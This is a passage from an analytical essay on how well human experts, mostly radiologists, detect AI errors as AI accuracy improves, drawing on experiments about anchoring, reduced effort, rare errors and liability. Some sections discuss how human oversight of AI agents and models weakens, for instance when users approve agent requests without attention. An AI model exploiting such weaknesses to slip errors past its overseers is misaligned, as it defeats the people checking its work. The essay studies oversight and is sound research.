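Without AI, the physicians were right on 45% of the images that the AI got right and on about 25% of those it got wrong. They had seen no advice for these images, so wrong advice cannot explain the difference. When physicians did see the AI's diagnosis on its own, they scored 64% where it was right and 27% where it was wrong, so wrong advice didn't visibly lower their score. (The advice may still have moved some of them from one wrong answer to another.)

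The AI failed on only eight images, and the margins of error are wide, at 33% to 58% for the first figure and 10% to 39% for the second. Physicians had 14 answers to choose from and could be wrong in a different way from the AI, so the 25% doesn't measure how often the two disagreed. The AI is also a neural network from 2017, and its errors may differ from those of a 2026 system.

Breast screening is a better test because the readers are specialists and the AI outperforms them. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI with 1,258 readers from Britain's screening programme. Just over half were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers with advanced training. They read test sets of difficult mammograms without AI help. The AI was better at separating cancerous from healthy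 breasts, with an area under the curve of 0.942 against 0.878 for the average reader (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

The average specialist reader missed about 17% of the 328 tumours. For the 13 tumours that the AI did not mark at all, however, the median share of readers who missed each one was 62.6%. This sample is small and excludes tumours that the AI marked but scored too low to recall. The comparison also does not cover false alarms.

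*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports how many of 454 breast cancers an AI and radiologists found on mammograms. All the women had already had cancer in the other breast. The AI and the radiologists both found 205 of the cancers, only the AI found 66, only the radiologists found 38, and neither found 145. The radiologists therefore found 76% of the cancers that the AI found and missed 79% of those that it missed, so they agreed with the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

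All-case discrimination looks worse partly because the sample contains no healthy breasts, on which radiologist and AI would usually agree correctly. Some of the 145 cancers may also have been invisible on a mammogram, since doctors found them by ultrasound, MRI or other means. No one, however skilled, could have caught errors on those cancers by looking at the image again.

For current language models, the best evidence comes from a company with a stake in the result. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested eight physicians and five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 invented primary-care cases. The AI systems named the intended diagnosis in 67% to 82% of cases and the physicians in 57%. All five systems missed the diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician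 who took the case missed it too. If the eight cases had been no harder than average for the physicians, all the physicians who took a case should have missed the diagnosis in three or four of them at most.

The makers of Doctorina, the highest-scoring system, wrote the study, and they treat this part of the analysis as exploratory. Cases that five AI systems all got wrong are also an extreme sample. When every AI system and every doctor misses the intended diagnosis, the answer key may be wrong.

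### Errors that only the AI makes

An expert's ability to tell right AI advice from wrong depends on which cases the AI improves on, as well as how much it improves. Suppose the newer AI had instead reached 93.2% accuracy by getting 92% of the easy cases and 98% of the hard ones right. The expert, judging unaided, would then disagree with 92% of its errors, and her d′ across all cases would be 2.49, higher than with the older AI.

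There is some evidence that the cases that are difficult for people can differ from those that are difficult for AI. In the study by Nkansah and colleagues, the physicians' accuracy fell from 64% on the simplest cases to 37% on the most complex, while Doctorina's fell only from 84% to 80%. Its errors were not concentrated in the cases the researchers had rated as complex. The company also ran the system twice and, judging by the published figures, about a third of the first run's errors did not recur in the second. Errors that vary between runs are partly due to chance, and some of them may occur in cases that a physician finds easy.

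Amoei and colleagues list other failures with no close human counterpart. Language models invent content, endorse unsafe premises, and change their answer when the same clinical facts come in a different order. Doctors are more likely to make errors when they are tired or burnt out. But a model trained on medical writing may have picked up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors.

Some errors would look absurd to a specialist. In one mammogram from the British test sets, only 9% of readers missed a 17-millimetre tumour, but the AI gave it a score of 7, below the recall threshold of 10. The AI gave its highest score, 15, to a spot behind the nipple that hardly any reader had marked. A specialist who saw the AI's marks would probably have recognised the mistake easily.

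It is harder to say how common such errors are. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that the humans missed, so the two seem to overlook different kinds of tumour. But because the study included only disagreements, it leaves out every cancer that both missed.

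*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* avoids that problem but has only 30 mammograms. The AI did badly on seven and most radiologists failed on six, with one mammogram in both groups. If the errors were independent, we would expect an overlap of about 1.4. The result is therefore consistent with independence, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a moderate tendency for the AI and radiologists to fail on the same mammograms.

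Outside medicine, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that an AI and human experts made nearly independent errors, even though the AI was much more accurate. Two small fine-tuned language models, working together, judged 56 of 89 management research pitches correctly, while the majority vote of 48 experts was correct on 37. The experts' vote was right almost as often when the AI was wrong (39% of pitches) as when the AI was right (43%), but it would still have missed most of the AI's errors.

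*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlap on questions about AI safety. Committees of people scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on about 13% of all items, which is a little over a third of the AI's errors. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. The correlation between the two AI models tested, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60, so a person was a more independent check on either model than the other model was.

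If independence makes a good checker, the checker might not need to be more capable than the AI. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a similar idea with small language models. They had one model answer questions and measured how improbable each answer was according to a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, how well the second model flagged errors was unrelated to how much more capable it was than the first. They suggest that differences in design mattered more. But a stronger checker did help on open-ended factual questions. Most of the checkers were at least as capable as the model they checked, so the experiment is only weak evidence that experts who are less accurate than the AI can still catch its errors.

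### Testing whether experts know something the AI doesn't

An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm may still know things the algorithm can't take into account, such as what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient to hospital. A standard points score, far simpler than a modern AI, estimates the risk from nine items such as blood pressure and pulse.

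The score looked better than the doctors on accuracy alone. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% of all patients turned out to need admission, so 55% of the doctors' decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The test starts by pairing patients whose nine values are identical. Any algorithm that uses only those values must give both patients in a pair the same result. A computer then tosses a coin for each pair and, on heads, swaps the doctors' two decisions. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine values, the swapped decisions should be about as good as the real ones. The computer repeats this 1,000 times and counts the errors each time. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost every swapped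 set, the doctors must have used information beyond the nine values.

The test shows that the doctors had extra information but used it to good effect in only a few pairs. Among 1,000 identical pairs of patients, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in 2, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had fared alike. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but don't count towards the score.

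Because no two X-rays are identical, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) looks instead for groups of patients that a set of algorithms cannot tell apart. The study used 500 chest X-rays to test how well eight leading models from a public competition could identify patients with a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists, who saw only the X-rays, were about as accurate overall as the models. All eight models reported a collapse in 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, so their predictions cannot be used to tell which patients in that group are healthy.

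The radiologists could tell correct reports from false ones to some extent. One agreed with 84% of the correct reports of a collapse and 57% of the false ones, a d′ of 0.8. The other two had d′ values of about 0.5 and 0.6. All three scored well above chance in a group where the models themselves could not tell correct reports from false ones.

Keeping their own readings would not have made the radiologists' overrides very useful, however. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. The three radiologists would have overridden the models 99 times in total and been right 46 times. The correct answers came from a majority vote of other radiologists, which may have favoured human readers over the models.

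In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the ideal decision-maker from their earlier framework to value such knowledge. The most the expert's judgement could add is the increase in the ideal decision-maker's score when it has both that judgement and the AI's output, rather than the AI's output alone. Reversing the roles gives the value of the AI to the expert.

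Whether that value lasts as the AI improves depends on where the expert's knowledge comes from. The three radiologists had only the image, which the models also had, so a better model could learn to detect what they detected. In the emergency department, the algorithm lacked a fact about blood thinners that no better analysis of its nine values could replace, so the doctors would keep their advantage until someone gave the algorithm that fact. The same question applies to radiologists who know a patient's history, and to people who judge a language model's answers as their lead in knowledge shrinks.

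## How seeing the AI's answer changes the expert's judgement

A radiologist is a weaker check on the AI when both find the same cases hard, even if she never sees its answer. Seeing the answer may also change what she looks for, how long she looks, and how sure she wants to be before she contradicts it. Any of these changes can lead her to sign a report that contains an AI error, but not all of them make her worse at telling right advice from wrong.

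### Anchoring

People who hear an answer before working out their own tend to settle on one close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring among the biases that impede human oversight, because people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. Anchoring comes from seeing the answer first, so it can happen with a poor AI as well as a good one.

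Whether seeing the AI's answer lowers discrimination depends on how it affects the expert's judgement. If the AI's mark on the left lung makes any suggested nodule, real or not, look somewhat more convincing, both bell curves move up the scale by the same amount. The distance between them stays the same, and the effect is the same as lowering her acceptance threshold. But the mark may also change what she examines. She may study the marked spot and mistake two crossing vessels for signs of a nodule. When the AI reports a clear scan, she may skip the area behind the rib where she would have found a real nodule. Her impression of the case then comes partly from the advice itself, and wrong advice starts to look as convincing as right advice.

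Suppose the radiologist who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, perceives whatever the AI reports in some share of cases and reads the rest as she would alone. If this happens in half of all cases, her all-case d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.03, the same as if she switched to the AI's answer at random in half of their disagreements. If it happens in four cases out of five, her d′ falls to 0.76, and it reaches zero only if she never forms an impression of her own.

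Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe a nursing experiment in which AI advice had a very large effect, in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10 and always had the patient's vital signs and lab results. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw the AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

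When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even where the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. In those cases, participants still followed the AI's estimate, shown as a solid red bar, although the evidence against it was on the same screen.

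A lower threshold could explain part of this, since participants moved toward the AI's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong. But Morey and colleagues report that the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses without AI handled easily, so shared difficulty can't explain the errors on those cases. Participants had the skill to contradict the AI, yet when they saw its prediction they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses also suggested that they did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. Morey and colleagues conclude that this happened because the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patient, not because the nurses were lazy or consciously chose to defer to it.

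That is fairly strong evidence that participants became worse at telling right advice from wrong, but the percentages come from the best and worst predictions. They also measure changes in concern ratings, which can't be converted into a d′ without knowing how often participants sided with right and wrong advice. Most participants were undergraduates, although Morey and colleagues say that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, told the health-care publication AJMC (2026) that a mistaken AI can also lead radiologists into errors on cases they had read correctly without it.

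The nursing experiment varied whether the AI was right about a particular patient. It didn't compare people using a generally accurate AI with people using a poor one, so it can't show that anchoring grows stronger as AI improves. It may, because a good track record would give an expert more reason to start from the AI's answer, but this is a guess.

### Reduced effort

Studying a case takes time, and an expert may decide that a good enough AI makes it unnecessary. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this into a small mathematical model about hiring. Each candidate is either good or bad, and *p* is the share who are good. An AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher scores. A number *a* measures how precise the AI is. At *a* = 1 the scores are worthless, and as *a* grows, good candidates score ever closer to 1 and bad ones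 ever closer to 0. After seeing the score, the recruiter can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that the candidate is good:

P(good) = *p s*ᵃ⁻¹ / [*p s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹]

The expert can then follow the AI's score or study the application herself. In this model, studying always reveals the truth but subtracts *C* from the value of her decision. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, studying is worth 1 − *C*, and following the AI is worth the chance that it is right. She therefore studies only the candidates whose chance of being good is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

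Dell'Acqua proves that a recruiter's final accuracy is U-shaped, first falling and then rising as the AI improves. The recruiter makes no mistakes when the AI is worthless, because she studies every application, or when it is flawless, because she doesn't need to. She makes some when the AI is between these extremes. The table shows one case, in which good and bad candidates are equally common and the effort of studying an application is set at a tenth of the value of a right decision.

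| AI accuracy alone | Applications she studies | AI errors she catches | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 96% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 88% | 98.4% |
| 93.8% | 20% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 79% | 99.3% |

As the AI improves, the expert gets worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though she still does much better than chance. In every row of the table she accepts all of the right answers, but she accepts a growing share of the wrong ones as the AI gets better. With the best AI in the table, she studies only one application in ten and still catches 79% of the errors, because she studies the ones the AI is unsure about, where most of its errors are. Even with a nearly perfect AI, she would catch at least two thirds of the errors.

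This depends on the score reliably showing when the AI may be wrong. Suppose the AI gives only a verdict, hire or reject. If it is right 89% of the time, following it is worth 0.89 and studying is worth 0.90, so she studies every application and gets them all right. If it is right 91% of the time, she studies none and gets 91% right. A two-point improvement in the AI's accuracy therefore lowers her final accuracy by nine points, because she now accepts all its advice, right or wrong. An AI that gives wrong answers with high confidence, as several models in the RadLE 2.0 radiology test did, would have much the same effect on those cases.

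Real experts make mistakes even when they look carefully. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort improved experts' accuracy without making it perfect, the combined performance of expert and AI would follow a J-shaped curve as the AI improved. It would fall at first, but with a good enough AI it would rise above its level with a worthless one.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which he already knew because the applications came from an OECD survey that had measured it. He randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, a high-performing AI, a lower-performing AI or no AI, and told them which they had. He also recorded how long they spent on each application and what information they opened in it.

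Recruiters with a better AI were less accurate than recruiters with a weaker one. They spent less time and effort on the résumés and were more likely to select the AI's candidate automatically. Recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for these results. They could improve on the weaker AI's advice, but with the better AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

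Dell'Acqua assigned the AI at random, so its quality must have caused the difference in effort. This is the most direct evidence that higher AI accuracy can itself weaken the human check. The drop in recruiters' accuracy alone wouldn't show this, because a recruiter who simply copied an imperfect AI might do worse than one who checked a poorer AI, without having lost any ability to spot errors. But someone who opens less of the application also has less evidence with which to tell good advice from bad. This is a single experiment on hiring, though, and recruiters may feel that less is at stake than radiologists do when looking for cancer.

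Mitchell and colleagues describe what may be the same behaviour in people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The same position paper cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. If that happened to radiologists, they would become worse at telling right advice from wrong even in cases they studied closely. Regaining that skill would also take them longer than starting to pay attention again.

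### Rare errors

With a 99% accurate AI, an expert could review a hundred outputs and find one mistake. Researchers have studied how rarity affects people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

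Misses alone can't show whether people's sensitivity fell or only their threshold for reporting a target changed. For example, if false alarms had dropped from 7% with common targets to 0.8% with the rarest, sensitivity (d′) would have stayed at 2.95 despite the 30% miss rate.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a condition where the target appeared in 1% to 30% of trials and one where it appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people shifted their threshold toward "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. Earlier vigilance experiments, in which people had to respond to an occasional odd sound or light, also found that rarity affected only the threshold.

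When a radiologist checks an AI's advice, the rare target is an AI error, and reporting "nothing there" means accepting the advice. If the results also apply to this task, rare errors make her more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, but leave her ability to tell the two apart roughly unchanged. This effect should grow as the AI improves, because the threshold for reporting a target shifted more when targets were rarer. Part of the shift is reasonable, since an expert should accept more advice from a more accurate AI.

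Expertise did not reliably prevent the shift, as radiologists and airport security officers changed their thresholds about as much as novices did. Immediate feedback made the shift larger, apparently because people who were repeatedly told there was nothing to find came to expect nothing. Without feedback, thresholds did not shift in some experiments, and in related tasks people who rarely saw a target even began to accept weaker examples as targets. Radiologists seldom learn within seconds whether they were right to accept the AI's advice, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces where feedback is scarce. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in smaller studies, which suggests that journals may have published mainly the striking results.

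The finding on sensitivity is reassuring on average, but individual studies could still find a loss or a gain. Evidence also suggests that people search less thoroughly for rare things. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many missed targets to people giving up before their eyes reached the target. It also cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had not looked at directly. Experts can't recognise an AI's error in a part of the scan they never looked at. Measured d′ may hold up despite this because someone who gives up early has fewer chances both to find the target and to raise a false alarm.

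Watching a reliable machine is only partly like searching an image. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in the vigilance experiments appeared only briefly, while a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Those experiments are therefore closer to monitoring an automated process in real time than to reading scans. Cancers are also rarer in screening than targets are in most search experiments, where they appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. If there were four and an AI found nine in ten of them, a reader would meet a cancer that the AI had missed about once in 2,500 women. Very few experiments use targets nearly that rare.

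### The cost of being wrong alone

An expert may suspect that the AI is wrong and accept its advice anyway because she doesn't want to be the only one at fault. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models how this motive affects whether a perfectly rational decision-maker uses her own reading of a case. Examining the case takes her no effort in the model, so she always has a reading and never accepts the AI's advice just to save work.

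Suppose 60% of scans are normal, the radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly, the AI reads 75% correctly, and their errors are independent. One set of payoffs that fits the paper's example gives her +1 for a right answer, −1 if she and the AI are both wrong, and −3 if she alone is wrong. With these payoffs, overriding the AI is worthwhile only if she is more than two-thirds sure of her own reading. If the two penalties were equal, she would need to be just over half sure.

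When the AI is 75% accurate, there are 18 cases in every 100 where it reports an abnormality and the expert sees none. Of these scans, 12 are normal and 6 are abnormal, so she is exactly two thirds sure that the scan is normal. If the AI were slightly less accurate, she would be surer and would keep her own answer in all 18 cases. If it were slightly more accurate, she would accept the AI's answer in all 18. She already accepts the AI's answer when she sees an abnormality and it reports none, because normal scans are more common. So once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, she copies it in every case, and the share of correct final answers drops immediately from 81% to 75%. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this point the dependency threshold.

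The accuracy of her final answers drops by six percentage points while the AI is still less accurate than she is. As the AI continues to improve, their accuracy rises again, passing the old 81% once the AI's own accuracy does. There would be no drop if she faced the same penalty for being wrong alone as for being wrong with the AI, and got no extra credit for being right alone. She would then keep using her own reading until the AI was about 86% accurate, and by that point she would lose nothing by deferring. If she got enough extra credit for being right alone, the model predicts that she would make the opposite mistake and ignore an AI that could have helped her.

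After the drop, she accepts all advice, right or wrong, so her measured performance in disagreements would be at chance even though she reads images as well as before. The drop is sudden because we assumed that all her readings are equally convincing. A real radiologist has both faint and strong suspicions. Under the same penalties, she would give up the faint ones first and keep contradicting the AI when she was very sure. Her threshold for accepting advice would be lower, with d′ unchanged.

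Juries may well impose such penalties. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues told more than 1,300 members of the public about patients suing radiologists over a missed finding. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, for a missed brain bleed, a little over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. Half did when the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it. Participants therefore penalised radiologists far more for being wrong alone than for making the same mistake as the AI, as Lagziel and Tsodikovich assume.

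The same team used the brain bleed case again in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. In the scenario, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a 50-year-old patient arrives with signs of a stroke, and the AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal. The radiologist reports no bleed, so the treating doctor gives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse and leaves the patient with irreversible brain damage. Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked at it first without the AI and then again with the flag, and found no bleed either time.

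After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. After the double reading, 74 of 140 (53%) did, close to the level in the earlier study when there was no AI. The radiologist made the same mistake and contradicted the same correct advice in both versions, so participants were judging the process. The study didn't investigate their reasons, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Participants also read a short description online individually, with no courtroom, expert witnesses or deliberation.

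We can estimate how far verdicts like these should move a radiologist's threshold for contradicting the AI. Suppose she cared only about not losing in court, and juries treated a shared false alarm like a shared miss, which neither study tested. If she had a 75% chance of losing when she alone was wrong and a 50% chance when the AI was wrong too, she should contradict it only when more than 60% sure. After a double reading, which lowers the 75% to 53%, the threshold would be about 51%. These are modest shifts from 50%, although a radiologist who dreads a lawsuit may overreact. Grayson Baird, a co-author, thinks radiologists already have too much reason to agree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

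Higher AI accuracy could indirectly strengthen this incentive. In the 2025 experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people who aren't told this assume the AI is almost never wrong. If the AI's error rate were tiny, disclosing it would help the radiologist's defence less.

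### Which mechanisms could reduce discrimination to chance

Reduced effort could most directly leave experts unable to tell right advice from wrong. An expert who hasn't examined a patient's scan has no information about that patient that could reveal a wrong answer, except any uncertainty the AI reports. Reduced effort also has the best evidence of becoming a stronger influence as the AI gets more accurate. Anchoring could have the same effect if the expert's impression of the case came entirely from the advice. The nursing results suggest that a prominent prediction can move people a long way in that direction, but they don't show that a more accurate AI moves them further.

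If rare errors and fear of liability change only the expert's threshold for accepting advice, they can't reduce d′ to zero, but they can make a d′ above zero very hard to detect. A radiologist with a d′ of 1.68 who accepts 99.9% of right advice will also accept 92% of wrong advice. In a study with five wrong suggestions per person, she would often look the same as someone who accepts everything. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking how convincing each suggestion was. If she still rated the wrong ones lower, she could still tell right advice from wrong, even though she was no longer acting on it.

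A radiologist with a very low threshold for accepting the AI's advice may soon get worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If she knows that she will sign whatever the AI reports, because its errors are so rare or because contradicting it is too risky, nothing she found in the scan would change her report, so she has little reason to study it.

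## Radiology: what readers do when the AI is wrong

Researchers need many examples of wrong advice to study how radiologists handle it, so most have created the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the AI was fake and the researchers had planted the errors. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

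| Average experience with mammograms | Grades right after a right suggestion | Grades right after a wrong suggestion | Wrong suggestions accepted, at most | All-case d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% | about 0 |
| 13 months (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.2 |
| 11 years (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.8 |

The last two columns follow from the published percentages. BI-RADS has several grades, so a radiologist who gives a wrong grade after a wrong suggestion has either copied it or made a different mistake. The share of wrong grades is therefore an upper limit on how often radiologists accepted wrong advice. If the least experienced group copied all their wrong grades from the AI, they accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, about 80% of the time, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Even the most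 experienced group correctly graded fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

The wrong advice may not explain the whole drop from 80% to 20%, because the radiologists never graded the mammograms without advice. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge this, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 12 mammograms may have been harder. The wrong advice lowered an inexperienced radiologist's score by ten points if she would have got 30% of them right alone, and by fifty points if she would have got 70% right.

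One hint that the beginners did lean heavily on the AI's suggestions is that, when these were right, readers with five months' experience scored within three points of readers with eleven years'. That would be surprising if the beginners had relied on their own skill. They also rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own grading at 2 out of 10. A beginner should defer to an AI that is right 90% of the time, but this one was right on only 70% of the last 40 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats findings from simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than as established effects, which seems fair here.

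Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's grades by one step so that the errors would look plausible. When the radiologists gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, they abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (34%). When they saw the AI's answer first, they followed the planted error in 65 of 180 (36%).

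In some of the 180 readings, the radiologist's first answer seems to have been wrong, so she had no right answer to give up. Unaided, the radiologists were right on 86% of the mammograms with unaltered advice. If they did as well on the mammograms with altered advice, they gave up about 61 of 155 right answers, or 39%. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report how often they switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, so we can't calculate d′.

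### False alarms and missed cancers

The kind of mistake the AI makes also matters. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists decide from chest X-rays which of 90 patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays once without AI and three times with a "normal" or "abnormal" verdict from a sham AI. The verdict was right for 78 patients and deliberately wrong for 12, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had realized the cover story was false.

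| | Wrong decisions without AI | Wrong decisions with wrong AI verdict | Estimated acceptance of the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted false alarms (8) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 71% |
| Planted missed cancers (4) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 31% |

The last column shows how far disagreement fell, calculated using Berger and colleagues' method. For the planted false alarms, it fell from 48.6% to 14.0%, a relative drop of 71%. These figures are from the session in which readers believed the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file. When they thought it would be deleted, the estimates were 60% and 25%, which is consistent with the liability motive described earlier.

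Radiologists may have accepted more false alarms because an unnecessary scan does less harm than an untreated cancer. They had also been told that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. Even without the AI, they found the images with planted false alarms suspicious about half the time, but almost never overlooked the cancers in the images with planted misses. The 33% comes from only 20 readings (five radiologists and four missed cancers), and its margin of error runs from 22% to 47%.

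When the AI's verdict was right, the radiologists did better with it than without it. Bernstein and colleagues report the rates only in a supplement, so we can't calculate d′ from the article alone. The article also doesn't give the radiologists' overall unaided accuracy, so we can't tell whether the sham AI, which was right on 87% of the X-rays, was more accurate than they were.

In an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, 46% of readings without a computer aid identified cancers that the aid had missed, compared with 21% of readings with the aid. By the same method, readers accepted 54% of the aid's wrong all-clears.

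*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors made by a commercial AI. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers had selected the cases so that the AI was right on only 32. It missed cancer on 14 and raised a false alarm on the other 14.

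Readers in this study moved toward the AI's answer when it missed a cancer, but away from it when it raised a false alarm. For the missed cancers, the median share of women with these cancers whom readers recalled for further tests fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, a relative drop of about 45%. When the AI marked a healthy breast, readers recalled 61% of the women, compared with 79% without the AI.

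One possible reason is that the AI gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. They may have found the low scores reassuring. Readers may also have recalled fewer women in general on the second reading, since recalls fell in both groups.

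*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that the readers handled the false alarms well. That is generous, given that they still recalled about six in ten of the healthy women the AI had flagged. Before they saw the AI's advice, they had recalled a larger share of these women (79%) than of the women whose cancer it had missed (71%). The readers and the AI clearly had difficulty with the same cases, although the researchers' choice of cases may have made the problem look worse than it would be in routine screening.

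Across both kinds of error, readers contradicted roughly 46% of the AI's wrong verdicts when reading alone and 39% after seeing them. The AI's advice only slightly reduced their ability to contradict its errors, but it led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is a bad tradeoff if a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall.

Eye tracking gave some support to the idea that readers search less carefully with an AI. When the AI missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 spots per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. This drop of about 6% looks small next to the fall in recalls. Neither the conference abstract nor the press reports give the rate at which readers accepted the AI's right advice, so d′ is unknown here too.

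A test in which nearly half the advice is wrong can't show how much harm these mistakes do in routine screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two people. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with the usual reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. Readers in the trial may well have accepted some wrong all-clears, but the AI helped them find more cancers than they missed by doing so.

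### How far experience helps

In the Milan experiment, the two least experienced radiologists followed 25 of 60 planted errors when they saw the AI's answer first, and the two most experienced followed 18 of 60. Each group had only two people, so one unusually trusting reader could explain the difference.

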